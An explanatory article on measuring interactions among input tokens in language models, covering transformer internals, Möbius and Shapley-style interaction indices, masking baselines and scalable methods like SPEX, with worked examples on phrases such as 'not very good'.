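# How language models represent interactions among input tokens

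## What it means for tokens to interact

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is sometimes a word but often only part of one. To write, the model picks a token, appends it to the input and runs again. Its output usually depends on how the input tokens combine. For example, "not good" means nearly the opposite of "good", and you can't work out what "break a leg" means from "break" and "leg". Researchers who study token interactions want to know which input tokens act together on the output, and whether the network merges them into a single internal representation that it can reuse.

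### Tokens

Developers fix a model's vocabulary of tokens before training, usually with byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that keeps frequent words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces. The splits depend on the statistics of a text collection, so they can look odd to a reader. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, give the example of "northeastern", which the tokenizer of Llama-2-7b, Meta's seven-billion-parameter model, splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces is related in meaning to "north" or "east". "Patrolling" becomes "pat" and "rolling", and "Hawaii" takes two tokens with a capital letter but four without.

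Different models also split the same word differently. "Elements" is two tokens for GPT-2 and one for LLaMA-7B. For this reason, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models via Interactions* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measures interactions between whole words instead of tokens. When a word is split, a model has to combine its pieces, just as it has to combine words into names such as "Neil Young", idioms and ordinary phrases. A lexical unit is any word or phrase that works as a single unit of meaning, whatever its length in tokens.

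### How a transformer combines tokens

Nearly all current language models are transformers or close relatives of them. The usual description of their internals comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It is the initial hidden state at that token's position. The hidden state then passes through a stack of layers, each made of an attention part and a feed-forward part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron).

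Neither part overwrites the hidden state. Each computes an update and adds it, so the hidden state after layer *L* is a running sum:

hidden state = embedding + all attention updates so far + all MLP updates so far

Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. For a given position, each head computes a weight for every accessible position, and the weights add up to 1. The head then takes the weighted average of vectors derived from the hidden states at those positions, transforms the result and adds it to the hidden state at the given position. Each weight depends on the hidden states at both positions, so a head at "hand" can give "green" a large weight in one sentence and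 "left" almost none in another.

The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, transforms the result, and adds it back to the hidden state. The simplest nonlinear function is ReLU, max(0, *x*), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

In a standard transformer, attention is the only way one token can affect another's hidden state, because MLPs and normalization steps process each position separately. *Sightline* (2026), a study of how data flows through applications built on language models, bases its theory on this fact. It notes that hybrid models are an exception because they replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also carry information across positions. Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with no layers, which predicts the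 next token directly from the embedding of the current one, so it can learn only which tokens often follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Tokens cannot interact in this model because earlier tokens have no effect on its output.

A model's layers could combine the words in "green hand" (an old expression for a novice) as follows. At the position of "hand", an attention head puts a large weight on "green" and adds a vector derived from it to the hidden state, which then contains information about both words. The MLP at that position receives the sum and, because it is nonlinear, can respond to the pair in a way that it would not respond to either word alone. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) places most of this combining of nearby tokens in the early layers and uses its common name, detokenization.

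Most language models also process text strictly from left to right. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that in the standard design, attention heads take in only the current position and earlier ones. The hidden state at "green" is therefore the same whether "hand" or "tea" comes next. A model can represent the whole group only at its last token or later, which is why so many experiments look at last tokens. Feucht and colleagues use the Space Needle in Seattle as an example. A model cannot attach facts about Seattle to "Space" before "Needle" arrives, because the text might turn out to be about "Space Jam" or a space station. They add that the rule is not strict, since a model may already have enough information after "The", "E" and "iff" to identify the Eiffel Tower. At that point, its representation of the group is a good prediction, because the remaining tokens have not yet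 arrived. Encoder models such as BERT do not have this restriction because their attention runs in both directions.

### Interaction as a departure from additivity

*Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) defines an interaction between two inputs, for predictive models in general, as any departure from an additive form. In an additive form, the output is a constant, plus a term that depends only on the first input, plus a term that depends only on the second. This meaning is narrower than the everyday one, in which two words interact whenever they have something to do with each other.

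*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why this departure matters with a model that scores film reviews as positive or negative. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that assign a separate credit to each word treat "never" and "fails" as positive. But masking "never", which means replacing it with a neutral stand-in, turns the score negative. The praise comes from the double negative "never fails", which a list of single-word credits cannot represent.

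"Green hand" is the standard example for text generation. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled into Symbolic Concepts?*, consider the input "he is a green hand in painting means that he is a", which a model should continue with "beginner". They score the output by the log-odds of that word, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the model gives it, and they mask words by replacing them with a padding token. If "green" and "hand" interact strongly, their interaction raises the score for "beginner", and masking either word removes that increase.

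Shen and colleagues use the phrase to illustrate the idea, without giving scores for it. With invented scores, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Words left unmasked | Log-odds of "beginner" (invented) |
|---|---|
| neither | −6.0 |
| "green" only | −5.0 |
| "hand" only | −5.5 |
| both | 1.0 |

On its own, "green" raises the score by 1.0 and "hand" raises it by 0.5. If the effects simply added up, both words together would bring the score to −4.5, a probability of about 1%. The actual score is 1.0, or about 73%. The difference, 5.5, is the interaction. Writing *v* for the score:

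interaction = *v*(both) − *v*("green" only) − *v*("hand" only) + *v*(neither)

This is the effect of both words minus the effect of each alone. The last term is needed because every score includes the starting value of −6.0, which the two subtractions would otherwise remove one time too many.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) gives an equivalent definition for pairs of features, as the effect of one when the other is present minus its effect when the other is missing. "Green" adds 6.5 next to "hand" and 1.0 without it, which again leaves 5.5. Starting from "hand" gives the same answer. The result can also be negative. In "an awful, terrible film", either adjective may be enough to bring the score down, so the second adds almost nothing and the two together have less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

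Whether tokens interact depends on the score used to measure the model's output. Suppose two words each raise the log-odds by 3, from −6 with neither word to −3 with one and 0 with both. They don't interact on that scale, because their effects add. As probabilities, the same outputs are about 0.2%, 5% and 50%, which looks like a strong joint effect. Interactions from two studies therefore shouldn't be compared without checking what each study scored. For groups of three or more words, the formal indices also have to subtract the contributions of the smaller groups within each group.

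### Acting together and being stored together

Everything so far concerns inputs and outputs, so a researcher could run the whole "green hand" calculation without seeing a hidden state. Whether the model represents "green hand" as one unit internally is a separate question, and the architecture allows either possibility. An early layer might merge the two words at the position of "hand", so that the final position only has to copy the combined meaning, "novice". Or the final position might retrieve "green" and "hand" separately and combine them just before the prediction. The two mechanisms could give exactly the same score for every masked version of the sentence.

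The smallest example of the gap needs only two inputs, *a* and *b*, each equal to 1 if its word is present and 0 if it is missing. Let the hidden state be their plain sum, and let the output be max(0, *a* + *b* − 1):

| *a* | *b* | Hidden state, *a* + *b* | Output, max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The interaction formula gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the output, which is a pure AND, and 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for the hidden state. The inputs therefore affect the output only through their interaction, although the hidden state only adds them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) uses this ReLU identity as the basic way for a neuron to compute an AND. The neuron is the last step in the toy model, but in the middle of a transformer it would add its result to the residual stream,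 giving later layers a signal for the pair that they could use.

Non-additive effects also appear in real models. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into a sum of separate features. They removed different subsets of the 16 most active features at one position, let the rest of the model run and measured the change in its behaviour. They proved that because the features add up in the hidden state, their effects on behaviour would add up too if the remaining computation were affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. But in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour they tried, the change included a part that no sum of individual effects could explain.

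Many of these leftovers were small. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median was about 2% of the variation. It rose to about 12% when the researchers described the same part of the hidden state with randomly rotated features, so the amount of interaction depends partly on which features one chooses. These were features at a single position, not input tokens, but they interact by the same mechanism as in the toy model, where a nonlinearity follows addition.

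Conversely, a model can represent an interaction that has no effect on its output. Suppose the toy model's hidden state contains three numbers, *a*, *b* and the product *ab*, and its output is *a* + *b*. The third number is a dedicated record of the pair, but the output shows no interaction because nothing downstream uses that number. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability*, a review of how several fields use the word "representation", that an internal state can hold relevant information in a convenient format and still play no causal role. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a case of this kind. When a model answered incorrectly, a probe (a simple classifier trained on hidden states) recovered the right answer from the final layer 74% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

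The field's vocabulary tends to blur the distinction. Shen and colleagues call strong interactions "symbolic concepts" that the model encodes, which sounds like a claim about the model's internals. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), from the same research group, are more careful in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*. They write that a non-zero AND interaction means the network's function as a whole is equivalent to one containing that AND, "although the DNN does not use an explicit neuron" for it. Masking can establish no more than this equivalence.

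### What would count as a reusable unit

If a model holds a group of tokens as a reusable unit, a researcher should be able to decode the whole group from one hidden state. That hidden state should also be able to replace the original tokens, and later computation should use it in different contexts.

Decoding is the easiest of these to satisfy, and it can succeed without any interaction in the hidden state. In the toy model, a probe that checks whether *a* + *b* exceeds 1.5 detects the pair perfectly, although the hidden state is only a sum. Hänni and colleagues therefore separate features that a threshold can pick out from features whose value a weighted sum can closely reproduce. The AND fails this stricter test in the toy model. Any weighted sum of *a* and *b*, with or without a constant, has an interaction of 0, while AND has an interaction of 1, so the absolute errors on the four input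 combinations must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 0.25 or more. *What do your logits know?* (2026) also restates the general limit that a probe measures whether information is available in a hidden state, not whether the model uses it.

Replacement requires more of the vector, because it must stand in for several tokens. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, illustrate this with "unhappiness", which reaches the model as "un", "h" and "appiness". They insert the hidden state at "appiness", a single vector, into a new prompt where a word would normally go, and instruct the model to repeat the word. If the model then produces all three tokens, that one vector has replaced three. Repeating a word is an easy test, though, because a vector that only listed the pieces in order could pass it.

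Testing for use in different contexts helps rule out a mere list of tokens, because such a list is of little help in finding a synonym or a translation. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) provides this kind of evidence. It looked for attention heads that copy whole words from earlier in a text, and found heads that attend to the last token of a multi-token word. The same heads matter for translation, synonyms and antonyms.

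None of the criteria restricts the vector's form. A plain sum of pieces would qualify if later layers relied on it as a whole across many sentences. A nonlinear combination that affected only one prediction in one prompt would not qualify, however complex it was.

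## How an interaction is turned into a number

Masking studies start from a function, *v*. For an input whose *n* words form the set *N*, *v*(*S*) is the model's score when every word outside the subset *S* is masked. So *v*(*N*) is the score for the untouched input, and *v*(∅) is the score when only the stand-in, called the baseline, is left. The notation comes from cooperative game theory, where *S* is a group of players rather than words and *v*(*S*) is what they can earn without the rest.

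Once a researcher has the values of *v*, the rest is arithmetic, but several kinds of arithmetic are in use and they give different answers. The phrase "not very good" is enough to show this. Suppose a sentiment model gives these log-odds for the verdict "positive" (the numbers are invented):

| Words left unmasked | *v* |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | −1 |
| very | 0 |
| good | 2 |
| not, very | −1 |
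| not, good | −3 |
| very, good | 3 |
| not, very, good | −1 |

A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, 3 to about 95%, and −3 to about 5%. "Good" alone is positive, "not good" is clearly negative, and "not very good" is mildly negative.

### The Möbius transform

The pair formula subtracts what each word does alone. Larger groups need the same correction at every size. Write *m*(*S*) for the part of *v*(*S*) that no smaller group accounts for:

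*m*(*S*) = *v*(*S*) − the sum of *m*(*R*) over all smaller groups *R* inside *S*, with *m*(∅) = *v*(∅)

In the example *m*(∅) is 0, so the terms for "not", "very" and "good" equal their scores, −1, 0 and 2. "Not good" scores −3, and the terms for its two words add up to −1 + 2 = 1, so the pair's term is −4. The term for "very good" is 3 − 2 = 1, and the term for "not very" is 0. The six smaller terms add up to −2 and the whole phrase scores −1, so the three-word term is 1. Adding "very" raises the score of "good" by 1 but the score of "not good" by 2, and the three-word term is the difference between these two increases.

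Substituting each definition into the next gives a formula in *v* alone:

*m*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*R*|) *v*(*R*), summed over all subsets *R* of *S*, including *S* itself and the empty set

This is the Möbius transform of *v*. Game theorists call *m*(*S*) the Harsanyi dividend. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) calls it an AND interaction because it contributes to the score only when every member of *S* is present. In the paper's example, "It is raining cats and dogs!", the words "raining", "cats", "and" and "dogs" together push a model towards the meaning "heavy rain".

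The transform can be reversed, because adding up *m*(*R*) for every group *R* inside a set *T* returns *v*(*T*) exactly. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the proof. In the sum, the score of each smaller set appears with alternating signs, and the number of appearances at each size of *R* is a binomial coefficient. If the smaller set lacks *k* of the tokens in *T*, its coefficients add up to (1 − 1)^*k* = 0, so only *v*(*T*) remains.

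The match is exact whatever the network does inside, because eight terms are computed from eight scores. The identity holds for any function on subsets, including the output of a network with random weights. Qin and colleagues nevertheless treat the match as theoretical support for regarding interactions as the model's own inference patterns.

### The Shapley value

A full list of Möbius terms is long, and many explanations of single predictions report one number per word instead. A common choice is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a game's payoff among its players. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) describes it as a random process that unmasks the words one at a time in random order and credits each word with the change in score when it appears. A word's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders.

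Three words can be ordered in six ways. "Not" comes first in two of them and changes the score by −1 each time. It comes second in two more, once after "very" (−1) and once after "good" (−5). In the remaining two it comes last and changes the score from 3 to −1, a change of −4 each time. The average is −16/6, or −2.67. The same procedure gives "very" and "good" 0.83 each.

In Möbius terms, the Shapley value splits each group's term equally among its members. "Good" gets 2 of its own, half of the −4 from "not good", half of the 1 from "very good" and a third of the 1 from the whole phrase, which comes to 0.83. "Very" also gets 0.83, so the two words look like equally mild praise, and the values don't show that "good" adds 2 to an empty sentence but subtracts 2 after "not". A model with no interactions that always added −2.67 for "not" and 0.83 for each of the other words would have the same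 Shapley values.

The Shapley value is popular because it is the only way of dividing a score among single words that has four properties:

- Efficiency: the values add up to *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅), which is −1 here.
- Symmetry: two words that always have the same effect get the same value.
- Dummy: a word that never changes the score gets 0.
- Linearity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, its values are the sums of theirs.

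All four requirements extend naturally to groups of words. However, *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) explains that the group versions no longer determine a unique answer, so every interaction index has to add a requirement, and some also drop one.

### How the indices treat larger groups

The indices for pairs share a building block, the discrete derivative. For words *i* and *j*, with some other set of words *T* already unmasked, it is

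Δ(*T*) = *v*(*T* with *i* and *j*) − *v*(*T* with *i*) − *v*(*T* with *j*) + *v*(*T*)

The pair "not" and "good" has two contexts. With "very" masked, Δ is −4. With "very" present, Δ is −1 + 1 − 3 + 0 = −3. The Möbius term is Δ in the empty context, which is −4 here. The Shapley-style indices are weighted averages of Δ over all contexts, so for this pair they lie between −4 and −3.

The **Shapley interaction index** for a group of *s* words weights each context of *t* other words by *t*!(*n* − *t* − *s*)!/(*n* − *s* + 1)!. With three words, each of a pair's two contexts gets a weight of one half, and "not good" scores −3.5. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) credits Grabisch and Roubens (1999) with the first set of axioms for the index, and notes that it equals the Shapley value for a single player. The index satisfies linearity, symmetry and dummy. According to *SHAP-IQ*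 (2023), adding a recursive axiom makes it unique. Under this axiom, the interaction of a pair is the Shapley value of one word when the other is always present, minus its value when the other is always absent. "Not" is worth −4.5 when "good" is always present and −1 when "good" is always absent, so the difference is again −3.5.

The index does not satisfy efficiency. Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate this with the three-input function *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *c* *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃. The product term contributes *c*, but the index gives *c*/2 to each of the three pairs, a total of 1.5*c*. The excess grows with the size of the group. For a pure AND of *n* words worth 1, the pair scores add up to *n*/2, which is 10 for a 20-word AND.

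**The Shapley-Taylor index.** Dhamdhere and colleagues restored efficiency. The user first chooses a maximum order *k*, the largest group that will get a score. Groups smaller than *k* get their Möbius term. Groups of exactly *k* words also get equal shares of all the larger terms that contain them. For pairs with *k* = 2, the formula is

index = (2/*n*) Σ Δ(*T*) / C(*n* − 1, *t*), where C(*n* − 1, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* items from *n* − 1

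In the example, the empty context gets a weight of 2/3 and the context with "very" gets 1/3, so "not good" scores −3.67. Equivalently, splitting the three-word term of 1 equally among the three pairs gives "not good" a score of −4 + 1/3 = −3.67. The extra requirement is the interaction distribution axiom, which keeps the effect of a pure AND out of the scores of smaller groups, unless those groups are at the maximum order.

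**Faith-Shap**, introduced by Tsai and colleagues, fits scores for groups of up to *k* words so that the scores of the groups within each subset *S* sum as closely as possible to *v*(*S*). The fit minimizes weighted squared error, using the weights that produce the ordinary Shapley value when *k* = 1. It must be exact for the empty and full inputs, which guarantees efficiency. Only one index of this kind also satisfies linearity, symmetry and dummy.

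| Group | Möbius | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor (*k* = 2) | Faith-Shap (*k* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | −1 | −2.67 | −1 | −1.17 |
| very | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | −0.17 |
| good | 2 | 0.83 | 2 | 1.83 |
| not, very | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| not, good | −4 | −3.5 | −3.67 | −3.5 |
| very, good | 1 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Total | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

The pair scores of Faith-Shap and the Shapley interaction index coincide here only because the phrase has three words. With four or more, the two indices weight the contexts differently. Because Faith-Shap is fitted to *v*, its errors are spread evenly, and rebuilding *v* from its scores gives a result that is off by 1/6 on each of the six partly masked phrases. The Shapley-Taylor scores are exact for single words but off by 1/3 on each pair. When *k* is raised to 3, Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor both equal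 the Möbius transform, so they disagree here only because they have to fit a three-word effect into scores for smaller groups.

In this phrase the three-word term is small, and all the indices give "not" and "good" a strong negative interaction. When high-order terms are larger, the indices can differ in sign. Tsai and colleagues describe a task for 11 people in which a person working alone earns nothing and a group of two or more earns 1 per member, minus 0.1 for every pair in it, because some pairs don't cooperate. One would expect a pair score near −0.1, and Faith-Shap gives −0.091. Shapley-Taylor gives +0.1 because it scores each person by what they earn alone, which is 0, so the whole team's payoff of 5.5 is divided among the 55 pairs.

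Dhamdhere and colleagues give another case, a majority vote among three voters, where the Shapley interaction index fails. Any two voters can decide the outcome, yet every pair scores 0 because the +1 with the third voter absent cancels the −1 with the third voter present. Faith-Shap looks like the safest summary for ordinary use, since it at least has a stated target that one can check. For a question about one exact group of words, the Möbius term gives a more direct answer.

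All of these scores are symmetric, so we cannot tell from the −4 for "not good" whether "not" changes the effect of "good" or the other way round. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) splits interactions into directed parts by measuring how one word changes another word's attribution. The two directions can differ with gradient-based attributions but are always equal with Shapley values, where each is half of the Shapley-Taylor score. In the Shapley split, the 0.83 for "good" is made up of 2 from "good" itself, −1.83 from "not" and 0.67 from "very".

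Researchers have found similar reversals in trained models. Dhamdhere and colleagues applied their index to a convolutional network trained on film reviews and found that one negation interaction in "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed" amounted to 0.778 of the total change in score. In a BERT model, Tsai and colleagues found an interaction of +0.818 between "Never" and "forgot" in a positive review, although both words had negative scores individually.

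### The baseline

None of these formulas specifies how to mask a word, and studies do it differently. Dhamdhere and colleagues replaced the word's embedding with zeros. Tsai and colleagues deleted the word. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, replaced it with the tokenizer's padding token, and Qin and colleagues chose a mask token for each of the 50 models they tested. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, leaves the input unchanged and sets the attention mask to zero at the chosen positions, so that other positions cannot attend to them.

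The choice of baseline matters because an interaction is measured relative to it. Suppose a network multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of 0, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. For the same network and input, a baseline of 0.5 gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25, and a baseline of −1 gives 4. Chen and colleagues point out that, in an extreme case, swapping the masked and unmasked states turns an AND interaction into an OR interaction, which needs only one member of the group to be present.

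The value of an interaction also depends on which words the researcher never masks. Qin and colleagues analyse multiple-choice questions and never mask the template around them ("Answers:", "A.", "B."). If one never masked "very" in the example, the interaction of "not" and "good" would be −3 instead of −4.

Singhvi and colleagues go further and keep all the words outside the pair. Their simplified Shapley-Taylor index compares the model's outputs for the full input, the input without each token of the pair in turn, and the input without both. It therefore measures Δ only with all other words present, while the Möbius term measures it with all other words masked, which is a very different context in a long sentence.

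### The output scale

The two words in the earlier example, which each add 3 to the log-odds, interact only when the score is a probability, and the sign of the interaction depends on the starting point. Starting from log-odds of −6, the interaction is +0.41. Starting from 0, the probability goes from 50% to 95% with one word and 99.8% with both, so the interaction is −0.41. Words with fixed effects on the log-odds can therefore seem to strengthen each other when the prediction is unlikely and weaken each other when it is likely, just because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1.

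The scale can also change which interactions look largest. In "not very good", the interaction terms for "very good" and for the whole phrase are both 1 in log-odds. In probabilities they are 0.07 and 0.15, so the three-word interaction is about twice as large as the two-word one.

Chen and colleagues, like Qin and colleagues, use the log-odds of the correct answer, which avoids the flattening. Tsai and colleagues explain a model's predicted probability of a positive review. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes Captum, a software library for attribution that scores a chosen continuation by summing the log probabilities of its tokens. Log probability flattens only near certainty. Captum's users can also substitute another quantity, such as the entropy of the output distribution.

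Singhvi and colleagues apply a softmax, which turns the raw outputs into probabilities, and calculate the interaction for every word in the vocabulary rather than for a single answer. They then divide the length of the resulting vector by the length of the unmasked output. This ratio covers the whole prediction, but it is never negative, so it cannot distinguish words that reinforce each other from words that cancel out.

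### What counts as one input unit

A researcher also has to choose the players. Qin and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, use whole words instead of tokens, and sometimes merge related words into phrases to save computation. Captum can similarly group inputs that belong together, such as a city and its state.

Merging words into one unit changes the result in a predictable way. If "very good" is treated as one unit, "not very good" has only two players, with scores of −1 for "not", 3 for "very good" and −1 for the whole phrase. Their interaction is −1 + 1 − 3 = −3, which is the sum of all the old terms that link "not" to a word in the new unit (0 − 4 + 1). The interaction between "very" and "good" is now part of the unit's own score. Entering "green hand" as one unit therefore hides any interaction between "green" and "hand". Splitting a word into tokens adds interactions between the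 pieces, which a word-level study does not measure.

The Shapley value of "not" also moves, from −2.67 to −2.5, although only the other two words were merged. The Banzhaf value is a relative of the Shapley value that weights all contexts equally. It gives "very" and "good" 0.75 each and the merged unit 1.5, which is their sum. However, it lacks efficiency, since the three Banzhaf values add up to −1.25 instead of −1.

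### The objection from unnatural inputs

Masked inputs such as "[MASK] [MASK] good" don't occur in ordinary writing. If a model wasn't trained on such inputs, they are out of distribution, and its response to them may reveal little about how it processes ordinary sentences.

The familiar form of the objection is that one cannot tell whether a score fell because information was missing or because the input was strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this is too weak. They argue that there is no ambiguity for one particular trained model, because replacing the words is what changed its output.

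Their own objection is that people take an explanation to show what the model learned from its data, but training does not determine how a model responds to inputs unlike any it was trained on. That response depends heavily on accidents such as the random starting weights. They give the example of a BERT model fine-tuned to rate single words. Masking the word always leaves the same input, a lone mask token, which never appeared in the fine-tuning data, so every explanation compares a learned score with a largely arbitrary one.

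This is a bigger problem for interactions than for single-word scores, because *v*(∅) enters every Möbius term. If the fully masked phrase scored 1 instead of 0, each single-word term in the example would fall by 1, each pair term would rise by 1, and the three-word term would drop to 0. The term for "not good" would go from −4 to −3 even though the scores of all the real phrases stayed the same. The problem is worse in longer texts, because the Möbius term for a pair in a 100-word text depends on four inputs, each with at least 98 words masked.

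Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how strange such inputs are to two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google. One was an instruction-tuned version and the other had been fine-tuned on the classification task. They replaced 10% to 50% of the tokens in film-review sentences and counted an input as out of distribution if the model found it less likely than 99% of the original sentences. The ranges cover three methods of choosing which tokens to replace:

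| Replacement | Instruction-tuned | Fine-tuned on the task |
|---|---|---|
| mask token | 93.3–98.5% | 0–0.5% |
| unknown-word token | 97.3–99.8% | 0.6–1.8% |
| attention mask set to zero | 62.6–80.9% | 0–0.1% |
| deletion | 19.9–81.4% | 0.3–2.3% |
| fluent text from an editor model | 1.3–10.9% | 0.4–2.0% |

For the general-purpose model, the objection is clearly right about mask tokens. The low figures for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh attribute them to fine-tuning, which makes a model more robust to corrupted text but also weakens the general knowledge of language needed to detect the corruption.

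One reply is to use a baseline that the model has learned. Qin and colleagues defend the mask token by arguing that it removes a word's meaning without creating out-of-distribution artifacts. That is reasonable for BERT, which learned to fill in masked words, and for diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked positions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that in a diffusion language model the mask token becomes a learned representation of "no information at this position", and that autoregressive models, which predict text from left to right, have no trained equivalent. Most of the models that Qin and colleagues tested are autoregressive, and the Gemma figures suggest that the defence does not apply to these models.

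Hase and colleagues propose adding a heavily masked copy of every training example, with the correct label, to the training data, so that masked text is no longer new to the model. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, and the models became much more robust to masking. This works for someone who is training a classifier anyway, but it explains only the retrained model, not the original.

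A third approach uses other possible words or tokens instead of a stand-in. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, average the prediction over the words that could have filled the position. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that generate text, keeping the position but letting any token in the vocabulary fill it. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use an editor model to write a fluent replacement that pushes the prediction towards another label.

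These inputs look natural, but they change what the interaction measures. If the likely fillers for "not" in "not good" are "very" and "really", the interaction measures the difference between negating "good" and intensifying it. A word that the context makes almost certain would get almost no credit, because the average over its likely fillers would be close to the original. No baseline is neutral in every respect, so it is sensible to repeat the calculation with a second one and trust the interactions that appear with both.

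### Why exact calculation needs 2^*n* runs

Each word is either masked or not, so an input of *n* words has 2^*n* masked versions. The term for the full group is the sum of the scores for all these versions, each with a coefficient of +1 or −1. Every score is needed, because changing any one of them changes the term by the same amount, and without further assumptions about the model, no score can be inferred from the others.

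| Words | Masked versions |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | about 1 million |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

At a thousand runs a second, 50 words would take about 36,000 years.

Small Möbius terms need far fewer runs. One pair needs four, and all the pairs in a 100-word text need 5,051. However, these terms are computed from almost fully masked text. An exact Shapley value averages over every context, so even a single word needs all 2^*n* runs. The same is true of a pair's score under the three Shapley-style indices.

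Researchers therefore approximate interactions. Dhamdhere and colleagues used integrated gradients, a single-word method that takes less computation, to pick a few influential words, then calculated exact interactions among those. This can miss a group whose members have little effect individually. Tsai and colleagues ran the model on a random sample of masked inputs and fitted the scores by regression. They tested this on film reviews of 15 words, short enough to run all 32,768 masked versions as a check. Faith-Shap needed about 890 runs to reach a set accuracy, compared with about 2,780 for Shapley-Taylor and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index, which they estimated by sampling word orders. Prompts of hundreds or thousands of words require stronger assumptions, chiefly that only a few interactions are large, and faster search methods, some of which use the Fourier transform.

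## Finding the strongest interactions in long prompts

Methods such as Faith-Shap need far fewer than 2^*n* runs, but they still fit a separate number for every group they might report. A 100-word text has about 79 million groups of up to five words, and a 1,000-word text has about 8 trillion. Kang and colleagues put the practical limit of such methods at about 20 inputs. Their algorithm, SPEX (Spectral Explainer), handles about 1,000. It assumes that only a few small groups matter, and it chooses its masks so that it can identify them from the outputs without listing every possible group.

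### The Fourier transform of the score

SPEX describes *v* with a Fourier transform instead of Möbius terms. For inputs that are either present or masked, this is also known as the Walsh-Hadamard transform. Each group *T* has a coefficient:

*F*(*T*) = (1/2^*n*) Σ (−1)^(|*S* ∩ *T*|) *v*(*S*), summed over all subsets *S*

The sign is positive when an even number of the words in *T* are unmasked and negative when the number is odd. For the empty group, *F*(*T*) is the average of all scores. For any other group, it is half the difference between the average score of the inputs with a positive sign and the average score of those with a negative sign. Adding up the coefficients with the same signs gives back the scores: *v*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S* ∩ *T*|) *F*(*T*), summed over all groups *T*.

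A pure AND of two words has a single Möbius term but four Fourier coefficients. The table shows them for an AND worth 1 and for the invented "green hand" scores from earlier (−6, −5, −5.5 and 1):

| Group *T* | Pure AND | "green hand" |
|---|---|---|
| neither word | 0.25 | −3.875 |
| "green" | −0.25 | −1.875 |
| "hand" | −0.25 | −1.625 |
| both words | 0.25 | 1.375 |

With both words present, the single-word signs turn negative and the AND column adds up to 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1. With only "green" present, it adds up to 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. The pair's coefficient for "green hand" is a quarter of its interaction, which is 5.5. In general, an AND of *d* words spreads over 2^*d* coefficients, each 1/2^*d* of its size, so a five-word AND becomes 32 coefficients, each 1/32 the size of the original.

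The Möbius terms are easy to recover:

*m*(*S*) = (−2)^|*S*| Σ *F*(*T*), summed over all groups *T* that contain *S*

For the pure AND, the pair gets 4 × 0.25 = 1, and "green" gets −2 × (−0.25 + 0.25) = 0.

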